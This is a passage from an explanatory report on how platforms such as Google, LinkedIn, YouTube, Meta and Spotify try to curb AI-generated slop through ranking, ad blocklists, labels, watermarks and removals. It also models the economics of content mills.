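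On the same day, Google banned "expired domain abuse", which means buying a lapsed web address and using its old reputation to rank worthless pages. The ban covers many of the revived addresses that mills use, but not magazines like *Silicon Canals*, which Brown Brothers Media bought while they were still publishing. Sites that break either rule may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google predicted that the changes would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%, according to MediaPost (2024). The studies that later found AI text in search results can't be used to test that prediction because they had no earlier figures for comparison.

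Google announces a "spam update" when it makes a notable improvement to its automatic spam filters. The best measurements concern the update of 18 to 21 August 2026. The software company SE Ranking tracked 100,000 US search terms before and after it. *The August 2026 spam update hit rankings 82% harder* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that 16.7% of the pages in the top ten fell below position 100, compared with 9.2% in a similar period in July. SE Ranking did not examine which sites these pages belonged to, so the figures don't show whether the update hit content mills or other sites.

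Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, looked at individual sites. GSQi's *Google’s August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) describes four that he doesn't name:

| Site | Effect of the August update |
|---|---|
| Template pages with AI text, on a sensitive subject, for several countries | Lost its rankings for over 200,000 queries |
| Automatic copy of Amazon's product listings, with AI text below them | Lost its rankings for over 14,000 queries |
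| Product information site with 1.5 million pages in Google's index | Fell across the whole site, including pages with real users' contributions |
| Site with over 250,000 pages that sent visitors on to riskier sites | Fell or vanished for nearly 25,000 queries |

Google can inflict heavy losses on very large sites of this kind. But Gabe found these four by looking for sites that had dropped, so they don't show how many mills escaped.

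Ordinary businesses seem to have suffered little from the next update, which ran from 24 September to 8 October. Peña de Luna (2026), in *Google closes the November Core Update and announces the December one*, followed 18 Spanish websites, mostly those of his agency's clients. They had 391 top-ten positions before the update and had lost 14 of them three weeks later. In a comparable period without an update, they lost 11 of 377. He estimated a 26% probability that a difference that large would arise by chance. However, the sites gained fewer new top-ten positions than usual, 6 instead of 13.

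His records also show why claims of enormous losses need checking. From 28 October, his ranking software reported that half of his clients' top-ten positions had vanished. It ranked a page about one car model around 40th, while Google's data put it first or second, with about 70 clicks a day. The August measurements predate this fault.

Google Discover has been easier to exploit than search. Waugh (2025) reported in *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings* that an invented story about free television licences for people over 60 was visible to 2.95 million people in Discover in November 2025. Google promised a fix, and in February 2026 it announced an update to reduce sensational content and clickbait in the feed (Google, 2026). It said people in its own tests found Discover more useful, but gave no figures for AI-made stories. Brown Brothers Media was still getting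 articles to the top of Google News in September and lost its place there only after journalists exposed it.

LinkedIn also relies on ranking. It often shows posts it considers slop only to the author's direct contacts rather than deleting them, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*. Its "Seems Like AI Slop" button supplies examples for training its detection software. Members used the button more than a million times in its first weeks, and LinkedIn says the visibility of posts it identified as slop fell by 40%, TechCentral.ie reports. The 40% figure is one of the few published that measure what people see rather than what a company did. But it covers only the slop that LinkedIn recognises, so if LinkedIn recognises half, the visibility of all slop has fallen by about 20%.

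LinkedIn claimed 94% accuracy in early tests but published no false-positive rate, according to Creative Collaboration's *LinkedIn cracks down on AI slop with 94% detection accuracy* (2026). If 40 of 100 posts are slop, 94% accuracy means six mistakes. If all six were acceptable posts mistaken for slop, LinkedIn would be hiding six of the 60 acceptable posts, a false-positive rate of 10%.

### Payment

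Advertisers don't need Google's help to avoid funding a mill. When a site auctions ad space, the offer includes the site's address, so a buying platform such as The Trade Desk can check the address against NewsGuard's list of AI content farms before it bids.

The list covers only news and information sites. With 3,006 entries, it could include at most 26% of the 11,552 slop domains of all kinds that TAG found. It could cover a larger share of their traffic if it includes the largest sites. Blocklists don't affect mills that earn their money by selling links.

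A blocklist that only some advertisers use removes only part of a mill's income, because the others still bid for its ad space. Suppose four advertisers bid $4, $3.50, $3 and $2.50 per thousand ads, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. If the top two adopt the blocklist and stop bidding, the space sells for $3. The mill has lost half its bidders but only a quarter of its income, which matters little if each article cost a cent. There appear to be no published figures on how much income listed sites have lost.

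The owner of a wrongly listed site bears nearly all the cost, because advertisers buy space elsewhere. If an honest publisher earns $1,000 a month from ads and loses a quarter of that, it loses $3,000 a year, and it may not know why its ad prices have fallen. NewsGuard's analysts check for such errors, but the company's announcement doesn't mention an appeal process or compensation.

Video platforms have more direct control because they pay the makers themselves. By mid-2025, YouTube had stopped sharing advertising revenue with channels that were clearly producing slop automatically, according to Weedon and colleagues. It later suspended payments to a channel that, by Kapwing's estimate, earned up to $4.25 million a year. But human makers of history videos told 404 Media that they had noticed no change since YouTube promised to act against "mass produced" videos. Their impressions are weak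 evidence about YouTube as a whole, but YouTube has not published better evidence of how much slop channels now earn.

Cutting payments removes a reason to make more videos but leaves existing ones in people's feeds. It also has no effect on makers who earn money elsewhere, for example by selling supplements or lessons.

### Labels

On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that people must label realistic AI-made images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram. If Meta detects an unlabelled post, it will limit the post's reach until the creator adds a label or wins a review. It will stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, points out that the rule does not cover obviously unreal material, such as soap operas about cruel fruit. The ginger cat cartoon would presumably need no label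 either. A realistic picture of a starving child would need one but, once labelled, could circulate as widely as before. The announcement is too recent for there to be any evidence of its effect.

TikTok has automatically labelled more than 3 billion AI-made videos, according to 凤凰网's *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese account of a *New York Times* investigation. Deezer labels AI music that its detector finds, while Spotify relies on musicians to declare it. Labels can reduce slop's audience if people can act on them. Deezer and Pinterest let users filter or limit AI content, and TikTok is testing a similar control in the United States. None of the three seems to have published how many people use these settings or how much less AI content they see.

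Labelling is also becoming a legal duty in the EU. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies that provide AI generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it. Anyone who uses AI professionally must tell the audience when they publish a deepfake or AI-written text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest. Text doesn't need this disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both rules, but an amendment in July 2026 gave providers of generators already on the market a few more months to add the marks.

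China's AI labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, put more of the work on platforms. AI services must add hidden data to what they generate and, in many cases, a label that people can see or hear. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms must check for the hidden data, label posts that contain it, and mark a post as suspected AI content if they detect signs of AI but find no declaration.

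AI labels show how content was made but not how good it is. *Venezuela Retweets*, the news programme with AI presenters and human reporters, would get the same label as the fake coup in France, while a human-written clickbait list would get none. The European exemption for reviewed text comes closer to a test for slop because it resembles Willison's question of whether anyone checked the material. But a mill can name an editor who never reads anything, and a list of hot springs probably doesn't count as a matter of public interest, so it wouldn't need a label anyway.

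Labels may not change what people believe, either. Weedon and colleagues cite research in which telling people that AI made something changed their views about who created it but not how persuasive they found it. The Columbia researchers also found that slop makers easily covered visible watermarks with their own branding.

Invisible marks are harder to cover. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that Google's version, SynthID, was in more than 100 billion items by May 2026, and that OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs have adopted it. However, makers can switch to methods that leave no such mark. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, people began asking the language model Opus 5.5 to write programs that draw animated videos frame by frame. These videos don't come from a video generator, so they would not carry its watermark. The paper's first author used to spend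 five days on a five-minute science video and can now make and check three to five in a day, and a mill that skipped the checking could work even faster.

### Removal

Most platforms have no rule against slop as such. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found that they typically ban AI material for the same reasons as other posts, such as fraud, hatred or copyright infringement. A dull but harmless AI video breaks none of these rules, so platforms usually justify removals by citing spam or coordinated behaviour.

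YouTube made its most visible removals around the start of 2026. Net Influencer reports that, of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels Kapwing had identified, 11 disappeared and five lost all their videos. Together the 16 had 4.7 billion views, 35 million subscribers and estimated earnings of $9.8 million a year. But the other 84 remained, and new networks were succeeding. In March 2026, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* described 26 channels that posted near-identical political videos in English and Russian. Eight had stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together.

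Google researchers have developed a system that groups related accounts and checks whether their videos share signs of mass production, instead of judging each video separately. The abstract of *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports that a major video platform used the system to terminate 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months. News reports have widely taken the platform to be YouTube, but Google has not confirmed this, according to Outlook Respawn.

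A second abstract titled *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), does not mention the terminations. It presents the system as a design and reports a test on 16,250 suspicious channels a week, with a false-positive rate below 0.05%, or at most eight channels wrongly flagged a week. The number of terminations is therefore less certain than the headlines suggest, and neither abstract reports whether viewers saw less slop.

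Some video makers who don't show their faces say YouTube's campaign has hurt them even though they don't use AI. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports their complaint that the recommendation system now favours presenters who appear on camera. YouTube has also been asking viewers to rate how much a video seems like slop on a five-point scale. Professional editors couldn't agree on which articles were slop, so these ratings are likely to vary a lot too. Writers on Substack have similar complaints about a Pangram-based tool that the platform introduced in 2026 to show whether AI probably wrote a post.

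Spotify said it removed 75 million spam tracks in a year, according to *SEOs Are Becoming The Tools Of Their Tools* (Jarboe, 2026). That equals nearly 30% of the 256 million tracks in the catalogue list that Wu and colleagues used. The removed tracks include duplicates and other bulk uploads, so the figure isn't a count of AI music.

| Platform | Main measures in 2025 and 2026 | Affects money or reach? | Reported result |
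|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Ends payments for mass-produced videos and deletes some channels | Both | 16 of 100 leading slop channels deleted or emptied |
| Meta | Limits unlabelled realistic AI content | Reach | None yet |
| TikTok | Labels AI videos and removes those that break its AI rules | Mainly reach | Over 377,000 removals in the first quarter of 2026 |
| LinkedIn | Recommends suspected slop to fewer people | Reach | 40% less visibility for the slop it identifies |
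| Spotify | Filters and deletes spam tracks | Both | 75 million removals in a year |
| Deezer | Labels AI tracks and keeps them out of recommendations | Reach, and so royalties | AI tracks get 1–3% of streams |

Only the LinkedIn and Deezer figures measure what people see or hear. Deezer's measures only partly explain AI music's low share of listening there, since AI music does badly on Spotify too. The removal counts measure how much the platforms did, and a higher count could mean better enforcement or more slop.

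### Companies that make AI tools and filter the results

Several of these companies profit from AI generation while fighting its worst output. Google sells video generators and owns YouTube. LinkedIn's AI features helped increase its subscription and advertising revenue, but its writing tools also contributed to a wave of poor posts, according to TechCentral.ie's *LinkedIn regrets its own AI tools* (2026). LinkedIn withdrew its AI publishing features in the summer of 2026. Tubefilter's *40% of LinkedIn posts are AI slop* (2026) notes that LinkedIn introduced an AI proofreader at about the same time as the slop button.

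In July, Meta promised to support a European agreement on making AI content easier to identify. It also released an image generator that used public Instagram accounts as reference material by default, but withdrew that feature after three days of protests. In *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, Stan (2026) saw a wider retreat by companies that had spent two years putting generative AI throughout their products.

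The companies argue that the same tool can produce both good work and slop, so they should act against misuse rather than against AI. YouTube told the *New York Times* that it has strong protections for people who use AI tools for legitimate purposes. Google's search guidance makes a similar distinction, describing generative AI as useful for research and for structuring original work. The argument is reasonable, and a ban on all AI content would have stopped *Venezuela Retweets*. But it lets each company decide what counts as misuse, even though the company may earn money from misuse as well as from legitimate use.

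Platforms also have a reason to control slop. Paul Shovlin, an AI specialist at Ohio University, said it first increased engagement on many platforms and then became a burden, because users could no longer easily find what they wanted. Platforms that lose users also lose advertisers. The incentives to allow slop and to control it conflict most when slop keeps people watching and annoys them only gradually.

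Google could show how much of the problem its own products cause by looking for SynthID marks in a random sample of the videos it removes and publishing the proportion that came from its generators. No such figure appears to be public. Some video makers suspect that Google will use viewers' slop ratings to train its video models.

### When a mill stops being worth running

A filter doesn't have to catch every mill, but it has to make the average site lose money. Suppose a mill pays $200 for an established web address and $100 for 10,000 articles, and each site earns $150 a month. Filters catch 90% of its sites after one month, and the rest survive for two years:

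average income per site = 0.9 × $150 + 0.1 × $3,600 = $495

In this example, each site costs $300 and earns $495 on average, so the mill makes an average profit of $195 per site even though it loses nine sites in ten. To make the business unprofitable, filters would have to catch about 96% of sites in the first month, or keep catching 90% and find the survivors within 11 months instead of 24. Rechecking older sites can therefore work as well as a large improvement in early detection.

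Raising the mill's costs would have the same effect. If a suitable address cost $400, the average site would lose $5. Cheaper text can't help the mill much, because the articles cost only $100. So Google's rule on expired domains could matter more than software that recognises AI writing. A mill can often evade that software by switching to a newer language model, which takes an afternoon, but it can't create an address with 15 years of reputation. It can still buy a struggling magazine, which is harder for Google to distinguish from an ordinary sale.

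Social media accounts are free, so platforms need another way to raise the cost of publishing slop. They can delay the first payment, as YouTube will do when it raises its entry requirement for Shorts revenue in February 2027. If YouTube deletes a channel before it qualifies, the channel will have earned nothing from Shorts ads. The delay will also apply to honest newcomers, who usually make far fewer videos and can't spread the risk over hundreds of channels.
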